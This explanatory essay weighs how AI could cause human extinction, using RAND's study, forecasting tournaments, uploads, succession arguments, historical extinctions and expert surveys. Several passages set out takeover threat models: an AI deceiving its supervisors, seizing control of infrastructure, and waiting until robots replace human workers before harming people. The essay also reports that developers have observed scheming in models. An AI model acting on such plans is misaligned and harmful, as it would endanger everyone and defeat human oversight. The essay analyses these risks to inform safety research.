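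The geoengineering result came closest to refuting the hypothesis, because human industry could in principle make the planet uninhabitable, with or without AI. Vermeer's article also treats pandemics as a plausible extinction threat, which is somewhat stronger than the report's statement that the team couldn't rule one out. The nuclear result applies to today's weapons. Dr. Geist, a panelist quoted in The Debrief, agrees that existing arsenals probably couldn't end the species, but thinks a determined country could build one that plausibly could.

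The authors considered each scenario separately, but they acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine several methods. This makes their findings less reassuring, because people who were safe from one danger might be exposed to another. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise thinks pathogens are most likely to contribute to extinction in combination with other factors.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

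- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

These requirements can also serve as warning signs. The danger would be growing if AI systems formed destructive aims, gained control of weapons or factories, became better at deceiving their supervisors, or could keep power plants running by themselves. Vermeer notes that developers have already observed a capacity for scheming and deception.

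The objective of killing everyone could come from people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists two broad paths that experts worry about, the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control. But few people want everyone dead. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to wipe out humanity but meant to spare its several thousand members. By most of the estimates above, they might have been enough to continue the species.

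Vermeer says none of RAND's three scenarios could happen by accident. That is a reasonable conclusion about those scenarios, but it doesn't show that extinction always requires intent. They leave out the waste heat from a growing machine economy, which could kill everyone as a side effect. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers loss of control the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction, partly because a system indifferent to people might alter the environment on a large scale.

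Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. These measures would make several routes to extinction harder for both people and machines, but they would do less against machines that already controlled the inspectors and the factories.

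### People too remote to be worth killing

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The forecasters worked in teams that wrote down their arguments, which Hadshar later summarized with the institute.

Many tournament participants thought that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult. One team argued that tracking down enough people would take so many resources that an AI would have to make extinction an explicit goal. Another pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people live in groups with no outside contact, twice the tournament's extinction threshold. These groups don't use power grids or deliveries, so they wouldn't starve if those stopped.

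One team compared remote communities to raccoons, which an AI would hardly bother to exterminate because they pose little or no threat to it. People elsewhere would defend themselves. Several countries have powerful armed forces, some stationed far from home or underwater, and AI could improve defences as well as attacks.

Participants with higher estimates replied that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has yet imagined, perhaps after improving itself. Some added that one successful attempt, or one careless developer, might be enough. The first argument makes it risky to assume that a list of known methods is complete. But it doesn't show that a suitable technology exists, or that a machine could build and use it before people responded.

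Remoteness would protect people much less from the by-products of industry than from a deliberate attack, because heat would reach a village without anyone having to find it. Raccoons survive partly because people leave them places to live, and machines might not do the same for people.

### Why survivors might not be safe

The Existential Risk Observatory responded to RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND had measured how hard it would be to kill everyone directly, whereas those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. A machine might likewise gain control by showing its strength, manipulating people's beliefs or hiring people to help. Once in control, it could cause extinction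 "by any means and over any timespan".

After the Netherlands surrendered, the occupiers and their collaborators murdered roughly 102,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews, about ninety times the number of people who had died in the bombing. Control of the country gave them access to population records and the help of local officials. Foreign armies ended the occupation after five years, but there would be no foreign army to rescue people if machines ruled the whole world.

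The Observatory also complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. A reader answered that critics should name at least one other method that would work, and that RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. RAND's findings are useful evidence about a direct attack, but they can't establish how likely extinction is after a takeover. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it.

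Having no deadline matters most if the danger continues from year to year. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. If the yearly risk instead starts at 0.1% but halves every ten years, perhaps because the machines settle on an arrangement that includes people, the total never exceeds about 1.5%. Machines that wanted people gone and could easily kill them would also have little reason to wait, so each peaceful century would be some evidence that the machines meant to keep people around.

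Forecasters' estimates can depend heavily on the deadline. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the tournament's superforecasters gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and people concerned about AI gave fairly similar median estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years, at 30% and 40%. Severe harm could mean a major fall in population, very low wellbeing or extinction. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe.

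### Machines that must win and machines that already rule

RAND's four requirements are much harder to meet for a machine that still has to defeat people:

| Requirement | A machine that still has to win | A machine that already rules |
|---|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Needed in RAND's scenarios | Not needed if its industry makes the planet unliveable |
| Control over physical systems | Has to be gained while people resist | Already achieved |
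| Persuasion and secrecy | Essential, because people could stop it | Mostly unnecessary |
| Operation without people | Impossible while people run the power plants | Possible once robots do the work |

A weak machine has to win quickly, because people who recognized an attack would isolate themselves and fight back. But it also needs people. If it killed the workers who supply its electricity and repair its computers, the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly shut down, according to the RAND report. The survivors might then have to cope with the ruins but not with the machine. A weak machine that wanted to survive should therefore wait until robots could replace those workers. One that didn't care about its own survival could attack earlier and cause enormous loss of life, but it would have trouble killing everyone.

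A ruling machine with a robot workforce has neither problem. It could spend centuries searching for remote communities, using a tiny part of its resources. The tournament's argument from difficulty then becomes mostly an argument about motives, because the machine could easily either kill the last ten thousand people or leave them alone.

Hiding would give people a good chance against a machine that might soon break down, but a worse chance against one that kept looking. Suppose a hundred hidden communities each have an independent 2% chance of being discovered every year. After 200 years, there is about an 83% chance that at least one remains hidden. After 400 years, that chance is about 3%.

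## Ways humanity could end or be replaced without being killed

Humanity could end without any machine killing anyone. People might merge with computers until little of the original person remains, or copy their minds into machines. They might leave the world to machines they regard as their children. Birth rates might also fall too low to sustain the population.

Whether these outcomes count as survival depends on what has to continue. On a biological view of personal identity, a person is a living human animal and ends when that animal dies. On a psychological view, which goes back to the philosopher John Locke, a person continues as long as their memories and character do, even in a different body. People who care mainly about civilization may be satisfied if human knowledge and values continue, whoever carries them on.

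### Merging with machines

Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) forecasts that people will merge with AI rather than lose to it. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he expects people to add layers of artificial neurons to their brains around 2045. Tiny robots would travel through the blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud. Kurzweil claims this would expand intelligence "millions-fold" (quoted in Picciano, *New Book*). He told Science Friday in 2024 that he still stood by the 2045 date.

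Kurzweil expects AI to beat all humans at every human skill by 2029, about sixteen years before the merger. Something else would have to keep people safe during that gap. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* objects that he treats progress as a straight line, although its history is full of dead ends. If brain interfaces take longer than he expects, the gap will be longer too, because AI research doesn't depend on them.

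Even a successful merger with machines might not last, because the brain would soon do almost none of the thinking (about a millionth, if the artificial part did a million times as much). The brain would also slow the artificial part down. If the artificial part ran a thousand times as fast, then in each second it spent waiting for the brain, it could do thinking that would take the brain about 17 minutes. People who bypassed their brains would outperform those who didn't, and competition could push others to do the same.

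The brain could still matter if it supplied the aims, just as a company's owner can do none of the work and still decide what the company is for. But the artificial part would then have to keep pursuing the aims of a much slower brain, so merging would still require developers to solve the alignment problem.

On the biological view, an enhanced person survives until their body dies. On the psychological view, they might survive even their body's death if the change were gradual enough, much as a woman of fifty is the same person as the girl she was at five. But someone can agree to every step and still end up as something they would have rejected at the start, which is the failure Soares fears. Consent also means less if people who refuse enhancement can't find work.

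### Copies of human minds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what would happen if the first cheap human-level AI were an upload, or *em* (short for "emulation"). Engineers would scan a brain and run a model with the same connections, so the em would have the original person's memories and habits. Anyone with a spare computer could copy it, and a typical em would think a thousand times as fast as a person.

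Copying drives wages down because skilled workers are no longer scarce. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to the cost of running one em, plus that em's share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two good ems to compete for the work. Suppose a computer for one em costs $2,000 a year and training an em as an accountant costs $1 million (both figures are invented). With a million copies, training costs $1 per copy. If accountants earned $50,000 a year, an employer could gain almost $48,000 a year from each extra copy. Employers would keep adding copies until the wage was little more than $2,000, which is too little to live on for a person who needs $10,000 a year for food and shelter.

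Hanson estimates that once employers could choose among copies of a thousand people and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would fall to at most about four times the cost of an em's computer and utilities. Governments could prevent this by restricting copying, but they would have to cooperate worldwide and watch closely for secret copies.

Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. That now looks wrong, because AI agents already write software and prove theorems, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. His argument about wages still applies, because AI agents are just as easy to copy as ems. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall too low to live on within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. People could still live well if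 they had other income.

### What ordinary humans would live on

In Hanson's scenario, ordinary humans live far from the crowded em cities on income from their investments. They own everything at the start. Their share of the world's wealth then shrinks, but the total grows so fast that they become rich. If an investment doubled every month along with the em economy, $1,000 would grow to about $4 million in a year. But someone with no investments would still have nothing. Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that the change could take as little as five years once it began, so everyone should have assets or insurance beforehand.

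The roboticist Hans Moravec had already proposed supporting people without savings by taxing robot companies to pay for pensions and gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth (*Robots Inherit Human Minds*, 1994). His earlier essay *The Age of Robots* reports a proposal by the automation expert James Albus to give every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries. Either plan would work only as long as whoever controlled the robots kept paying.

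Hanson expects shared laws to protect ordinary humans, and he also hopes that ems would spare them because many ems would have social ties to them. The economist Bryan Caplan objects on Econlib (2016) that ems would live through thousands of years in one human year, giving them many chances to turn on people. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within one human year would be about 40%.

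That figure requires about a hundred generations a year (1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39). At Hanson's typical speed, with 25 years of em experience per generation, only 40 would pass, and the chance would be about 18%, still very high for a single year. But Caplan chose the 0.5% for illustration, and the risk might fall as each generation grew up with laws that had protected humans for centuries.

Caplan later wrote on Econlib that his argument made it likely that humans would be wiped out within a year, but that doesn't follow from a 40% chance of losing their property. He doesn't expect it to happen, because he thinks employers would copy only docile, hard-working people, whose ems would pose no serious threat. He also considers the whole scenario extremely unlikely.

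Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. He thinks the em era may last only a year or two in ordinary time and says he can't predict what would come next, so his case for human survival covers a very short period.

### Whether an upload is the same person

Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. On the biological view, the volunteer dies in the scanner and a very good copy wakes up in the computer, while on the psychological view the person who wakes up in the computer is the volunteer.

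Copying creates a problem for the psychological view. If one scan produces two ems, each has an equal claim to be the original person, but they can't both be that person. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that somebody continues the person's memories and character, even if that successor isn't strictly identical to the person. On this view, having two such successors is not as bad as dying.

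Ems would face this question every day, because most would be copies made for a short task and then deleted. Hanson thinks they would regard deletion as forgetting part of their life, not as death. Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, quotes him as calling the deletion of a copy made a few hours earlier "a rather small loss". The reviewer doubts this because each em has experiences after copying that no other copy shares, so the longer it lives, the more its deletion destroys.

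Even if uploads count as survivors, they might be copies of very few people. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand people, or one person in eight million. A world with trillions of uploads and no biological humans could therefore preserve the minds of only about that many people. Caplan, writing on Econlib, doubts that simulated humans would be conscious. If he is right, such a world would contain no conscious people, however human the uploads seemed.

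Consent affects whether a scan wrongs someone, but it doesn't determine whether they survive. A dying patient might reasonably choose a destructive scan as their best chance of continuing. An employer who forced a healthy worker to undergo the same scan would be doing something close to murder, even if the worker's memories survived. If the biological view is correct, the scan kills both of them, even though the patient consented.

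### Machines as successors

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that intelligent robots could carry on human culture without human genes. People already keep much of their knowledge outside their bodies, in libraries and computers, and he expected machines eventually to maintain and extend that knowledge without human help. In his 1994 essay, he wrote that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, depending on one's point of view.

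Moravec wanted people to enjoy a long retirement first. They would keep the vote, deny it to robots and use it to protect their pensions. Engineers would build robots that enjoyed serving people. The Futurist (1999) reports that he later thought robots might surpass humans so far that people would live like animals in a nature reserve, or like pets.

The retirement might also end badly. In a 1995 Wired interview that Elon University excerpts, Moravec imagined a company that goes bankrupt and leaves its robots unsupervised in space, where they become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". They would eventually reach the Earth and turn its materials into machines. He was not worried, partly because he thought people were much more likely to be resurrected by robots than by their own biological children. But a resurrected person would be a reconstruction, so the retired humans would survive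 only on the psychological view of personal identity. The robots would also need good enough records and have to want to use them.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument:

- No government or organization represents all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
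- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton's successors could be AI systems or people enhanced by AI. His argument is about who holds power, so ordinary humans might live on after the succession. Its first step, that countries don't agree on how to run the world, is weaker than it looks. They can ban a technology without such agreement, as nearly all of them have done with chemical weapons. But they would have to keep an AI ban for a very long time, and they would be more tempted to break it than they are to break the ban on chemical weapons.

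Sutton also thinks people should welcome succession. He sees designed intelligence as the next great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He says people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring or as strangers. He calls the present situation "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. Moravec's retirement plan depends on keeping powerful AI systems as slaves. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued at a 2023 conference that this would be unethical.

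None of this shows that succession would be good. Death is inevitable too, and people still try to postpone it. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough reason to hand over the future, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand it to them. He added that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution to expect. He suggested raising AI systems as parents raise children, by teaching them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton doubted that everyone can agree on any values, but he accepted that change should be voluntary.

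That condition is hard to meet if Sutton's first step is correct and no organization can speak for humanity. People could then agree to succession only for themselves, yet a few companies could make the choice for everyone.

If no people or uploads remain, machine successors don't preserve anyone on either the biological or the psychological view. At most, they preserve a civilization, and only if they still value some of what people valued. Machines that stored every human book but cared about nothing in them would be poor successors. Caplan thinks almost everyone means biological humans when they speak of their descendants.

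### Too few children

Humanity could also dwindle while everyone lived a full and comfortable life. If women have 1.0 child each on average, a hundred women have about fifty daughters, so each generation is roughly half the size of the last:

population after n generations = 8 billion / 2^n

| Generations | Years, at 30 per generation | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 billion |
| 5 | 150 | 250 million |
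| 10 | 300 | 7.8 million |
| 21 | 630 | 3,800 |
| 33 | 990 | 1 |

In practice, the population would start to fall later, because several generations are alive at once. The world average is still a little above two children per woman, though South Korea's has been below one since 2018.

The decline would continue only if the low birth rate lasted for centuries in every community. Suppose 1% of people, or 80 million, belong to communities where women have three children each, and their children stay and do the same. Those communities would grow by half in each generation and reach about 4.6 billion people after ten generations, while everyone else would number fewer than eight million. But if more than a third of their children left and adopted the majority's habits, these communities would shrink too.

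Life expectancy would also have to stay roughly the same. If medicine stopped people from dying, each generation would add to the total, which would rise towards 16 billion (8 + 4 + 2 + …) instead of falling. Moravec foresaw robotic playmates and virtual worlds more moving than anything people have now, which might make many people less interested in starting families. But machines could do most of the work of raising children, which might make larger families more attractive.

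If people had too few children, humanity would disappear without anyone's life ending early, so theories of personal identity don't settle this case. If people freely chose to have few children, the end of the species might be sad without anyone having wronged them. A machine that secretly made people infertile would also kill nobody, but it would take away their choice. People who chose freely would have centuries to change their minds, whereas people made infertile might not find out until the youngest of them were too old to have children.

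## What past cases of overpowered species and peoples show

Machines have never taken power from people, so this section looks at the many times people have taken it from other species and from one another. A single example can support a prediction of extinction, as with the mammoths, or of survival, as with the gorillas, so it proves little. It helps to count many cases and ask what destroyed or saved the weaker side in each.

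### Counting similar events

A *reference class* is a set of past events that resemble a new one. Forecasters first estimate the risk from how often those events ended badly, then adjust for whatever makes the new event different. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for the arrival of machines that surpass people.

| What he counted | Weighted average over fifty years | Highest estimate |
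|---|---|---|
| Species that died out because a far more capable species arrived | 6.7% | 67% |
| Threatening inventions that ended humanity | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Products with a serious defect | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| AI accidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Asteroids, bioweapons and other known threats to humanity | 0.005% | 0.06% |

An ordinary average of his classes gives a chance of about 4% that machines cause human extinction by 2070. A geometric mean, which is more sensitive to very low estimates, gives about 0.03%, less than a hundredth as much.

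Some of the rates also rest on very little data. No invention has ended humanity, so the 3.9% comes mostly from the assumption that Freitas-Groff started with. Under that assumption, after *n* harmless inventions the chance that the next one is fatal is:

0.5 / (n + 1)

Seven harmless inventions give 6.3%, and eighty give 0.6%. The result depends on how many past inventions someone considers threatening.

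Freitas-Groff also estimated what share of people's present resources machines would control, and got averages of 16% to 26%. He concludes that machines are likely to take much more than they destroy, but that gap comes from his figures for governments, companies and automation. In the animal cases alone, the average share of species lost (6.7%) is slightly larger than the average share of resources taken (6.0%).

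He calls the exercise rough and recommends adjusting its results. He gives the animal cases the most weight, and they also have the highest average in the table, so it matters whether they resemble the human situation.

### Gorillas

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the danger of creating something more intelligent than oneself the "gorilla problem". In a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he notes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". In *If We Succeed* (2022), he adds that people would have to keep power over more intelligent machines forever.

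More than 300,000 western lowland gorillas live in central Africa, but their number fell by about 2.7% a year between 2005 and 2013, a rate that halves a population in 25 years. Hunters kill them for meat, Ebola has killed many, and logging roads open up their forests. Hardly anyone wants gorillas to die out. Mountain gorillas have done better, even though farmland surrounds their forest. In the Virunga mountains their number rose from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016. Rangers there remove snares, vets treat injured animals, and tourists pay as much as $1,500 to spend an hour with the gorillas.

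People's affection for gorillas saved the animals only where it led to laws, guards and money. A machine's slight concern for people would likewise protect them only if the machine acted on it. Gorillas have also benefited from living in forests that people found hard to reach, but remoteness would not protect people from machines that could build anywhere.

### Large mammals

Large animals disappeared from one region after another as humans spread across the world. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived. Australia lost all its land animals above 50 kilograms, while Africa and southern Asia lost far fewer. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, a genetic study of 139 surviving species, found that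 91% of them had also declined and estimated that large animals as a whole became 92–95% less abundant over 50,000 years.

Scientists still dispute what caused the extinctions of large animals. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, cites two recent studies, one attributing them to climate and the other to humans. Svenning and colleagues make a strong case that humans were responsible. Earlier ice ages were just as severe but did not cause such losses, and small animals mostly survived. The extinctions also happened at very different times, mainly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia but only about 600 years ago in New Zealand, which people had recently settled.

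If humans were responsible, there were few of them. Cardini cites estimates that the world's hunter-gatherers may have numbered only half as many people as present-day London. They wouldn't have had to intend the result, because large animals breed slowly. Suppose births in a population exceed natural deaths by 2% a year and hunters kill 3% (invented figures). The population shrinks by 1% a year, which the hunters would hardly notice. But a population of 10,000 would be down to its last animal after:

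ln(10,000) / 0.01 ≈ 920 years

Hunters who lived mainly on smaller game could keep killing the rare large animals whenever they met them.

The case of the mammoths suggests that a stronger side can wipe out a species through its ordinary activities. Machines wouldn't hunt people for food, but they might kill them all through waste heat. Like mammoths, people breed slowly, but they are far more numerous than mammoths were and could recognize what was happening.

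Africa's animals may have fared better because they lived alongside humans while human hunting improved, which gave them time to become wary. Animals elsewhere met skilled hunters suddenly. People would similarly have a better chance of adapting if machines gained power slowly, although the African animals had thousands of generations to do so.

Some large animals have recovered. Europe's wolf population has grown by more than 1,800% since the early 1960s, which Svenning and colleagues attribute partly to greater public tolerance. Mammoths were already extinct by the time that tolerance developed. Machines might also come to treat weaker beings better over time, but people would have to survive the early period to benefit.

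### The working horse

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. Cars, trucks and tractors replaced them, and by 1960 about 3 million remained, an average fall of 4.7% a year. If a horse lives about twenty years, roughly 5% of horses die of old age each year, so owners could have caused nearly all of this decline by breeding almost none, though they also sent many to slaughter.

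The number of horses in America later rose to about 7 million as people bought them for riding and sport. Horses therefore survived there because people were fond of them, but at about a quarter of their former numbers. A quarter of humanity would be about two billion people.

Usefulness protects an animal only until someone finds a substitute. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out, while its domesticated descendants now number about 1.5 billion. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people keep cows partly because they can't yet turn a cow's materials into something more useful, and that cow numbers might collapse if people learn to grow meat in laboratories. A machine that could build better workers from the resources people use would have the same reason to stop keeping people.

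Horses are an imperfect model for workers whose wages have fallen below the cost of living. Unlike horses, people can own property and decide for themselves whether to have children, so losing their jobs would put them in the horses' position only if machines also took their property.

### Conquered peoples

In the 1860s the American general James Carleton, who led a campaign against the Apache and Navajo, claimed that Native Americans were dying out as the mammoths had (quoted by Cardini). His soldiers forced more than 8,000 Navajo to march to a camp in New Mexico, and at least 2,000 died. Feeding the survivors was expensive, and in 1868 the government signed a treaty that let them return to part of their homeland. The Navajo Nation now has about 400,000 members.

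Many other peoples suffered enormous losses and recovered. By one estimate, 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, and the population had fallen by about 90% by 1600, largely because of European diseases, but also because of war, forced labour and famine. The Native American population of the United States had fallen to about 250,000 by 1900, but 9.7 million people reported at least some Native American or Alaska Native identity in the 2020 census. New Zealand's Māori population fell from perhaps 100,000 to about 42,000 in 1896 and is now almost 900,000.

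The fate of conquered peoples depended heavily on what their conquerors wanted. Britain wanted taxes and trade from India, and it governed hundreds of millions of people with about a thousand senior officials, who couldn't have run the country without Indian workers. Famines killed millions under British rule, yet the population grew. Settlers in Newfoundland wanted the coast and its fish but had little use for the Beothuk, who already lived there. The Beothuk lost access to much of their food, caught European diseases and disappeared as a people in the nineteenth century. Machines that still needed human workers would be more like the British in India, but if robots could do the work and the machines had a use for the land, they would be more like the settlers in Newfoundland.

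Conquered peoples also survived because some of them lived where armies rarely went, treaties left them some land, and some conquerors objected to killing them. They could adopt the conquerors' weapons and languages and marry into their families. Most of these protections depended on the two sides having similar minds and bodies.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that people last shared the Earth with other minds that spoke and built technology about 40,000 years ago, in ice-age Europe. It says those minds, the Neanderthals, died out at least partly because of our ancestors. The two groups probably competed for the same game and shelter, so their case is closer than the mammoths' to a rivalry with machines over land and energy. But Neanderthals were few and scattered, and might have died out even with weaker competitors. Because the two groups interbred, about 2% of the DNA of most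 people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals.

### How machines differ from human conquerors

Carlsmith points out that people can control much of the process that produces intelligent machines, whereas apes did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans. Machines also learn from human writing, which includes arguments against cruelty and accounts of what people want, while gorillas had no influence on what humans learned. But training may not produce the aims developers intend, as MIRI's comparison with the human taste for sugar illustrates.

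Machines and people can also talk to each other, unlike people and ants. Humans have never traded with ants for useful work, such as inspecting pipes, partly because nobody can explain the job to an ant. People could offer machines information, make promises and object to how machines treated them, at least while the machines had some reason to listen.

Other differences make the human position worse. Machines don't need the breathable air, food and farmland that gave every human conqueror a reason to keep the land fit for life. A reader commenting on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* speculates that machines might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop their equipment from corroding. Humans depend on crops, insects and a stable climate, just as gorillas depend on forests.

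Conquered peoples could learn to make or use rifles within a generation, but people might never catch up with machines that kept improving. Machines could also copy themselves much faster than settlers could raise children.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* objects to these comparisons because less intelligent species have often wiped out more intelligent ones. Intelligence doesn't guarantee a long future either. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. These facts refute the claim that smarter species naturally exterminate others, but they offer people little comfort because they also imply that a machine could be deadly without surpassing people in every field. In Freitas-Groff's data, the diet of mammals that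 reached an island mattered more than their intelligence. Each predatory species raised an island bird's chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals had no measurable effect.

### How far the cases support a probability

Freitas-Groff starts from an estimate that half of all large-mammal species died out after humans arrived. He then divides by eight, the number of great ape species, because the other seven caused no known extinctions, and gets 6.3%. Dividing instead by about 450 primate species gives 0.1%. These lower figures estimate what happens when any fairly clever animal appears. Machines that outperformed people in every field would be more like humans than like orangutans, so the 50% figure seems more relevant. But it comes from a single dominant species, so even a hundred extinctions are much weaker evidence than they would be if they were separate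 cases.

The extinction rate also depends on which victims are counted. It is 50% for large mammals, but about 16% if the count includes every mammal species whose present conservation status suggests it might die out within a century. It would be close to zero if the count were mostly plankton, which people hardly notice. Humans are large and slow to breed, like mammoths, but also numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything, like rats. Most conquered peoples survived, which suggests a lower rate, although peoples who vanished without records are missing from the count.

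Freitas-Groff thinks the reference classes justify concern about extinction, but he finds that most of them don't support a chance above 50%. Such rough comparisons can't establish much more than that. A forecaster who wants a more precise figure has to judge how much the differences between machines and past conquerors matter. Suppose the forecaster takes a starting chance of 4% from the past cases, which is odds of 1 to 24, and decides that the odds of extinction are five times as high because machines don't need air or food. The chance rises to 17% (5 / 29). If the forecaster also decides that training on human writing cuts the odds to a third, the chance falls to about 6.5%. The past cases can't show whether either adjustment is the right size.

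## How likely experts and forecasters think extinction is

Past cases can't settle how dangerous machines will be, so published probabilities of human extinction are mostly people's judgements. Some are for extinction alone, some are for extinction or permanent disempowerment, and some are for extinction if a takeover happens. The same person can give very different figures for the three without contradicting themselves.

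Even specialists confuse the chance of extinction with the chance of a broader set of disasters. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI says that the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey sees roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But the survey asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, so some of that 10% covers outcomes in which people survive.

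### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organizers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 answers (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. They asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

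The doubling of the median may reflect only a modest change of opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers in the 2023 round gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded. In the latest round 51% did, just enough to raise the median.

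The mean is higher than the median because a minority of researchers is very worried, with 26% giving a probability of at least 25%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median describes the typical researcher, but someone who thinks every researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean.

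AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that the survey can't show how much of the probability is for extinction. Some researchers mentioned other disasters in their written comments, which suggests that extinction's share may be low. The question also doesn't specify whether uploads count as survivors, and its general version has no time limit.

AI Impacts randomly assigns each researcher one of three versions of its question. The first asks about AI advances in general, the second adds "within the next 100 years", and the third asks only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the third. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause the disaster. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

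Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects criticism of the 2023 round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funders also campaign on the dangers of AI.

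AI Impacts replies that its invitation doesn't mention risk, and that about 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is strong evidence that the result didn't come from worried people volunteering. But the survey also supports Dietterich's other complaint, that respondents hadn't analysed the question carefully, because some had barely thought about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also finds that many AI experts know little about the core concepts of AI safety. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so more thought doesn't seem to lower people's estimates.

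Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a researcher may see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about a lesser harm that is almost certain.

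### Forecasters and safety leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its expert panel's views from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, and 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030.

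A sudden extinction caused by AI would also count as such a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster can't give it a higher probability than the catastrophe. How much less likely extinction is depends on how often a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity goes on to kill everyone. If one in five did (an invented figure), the experts' 10% chance of catastrophe would imply a 2% chance of extinction. Some panelists thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

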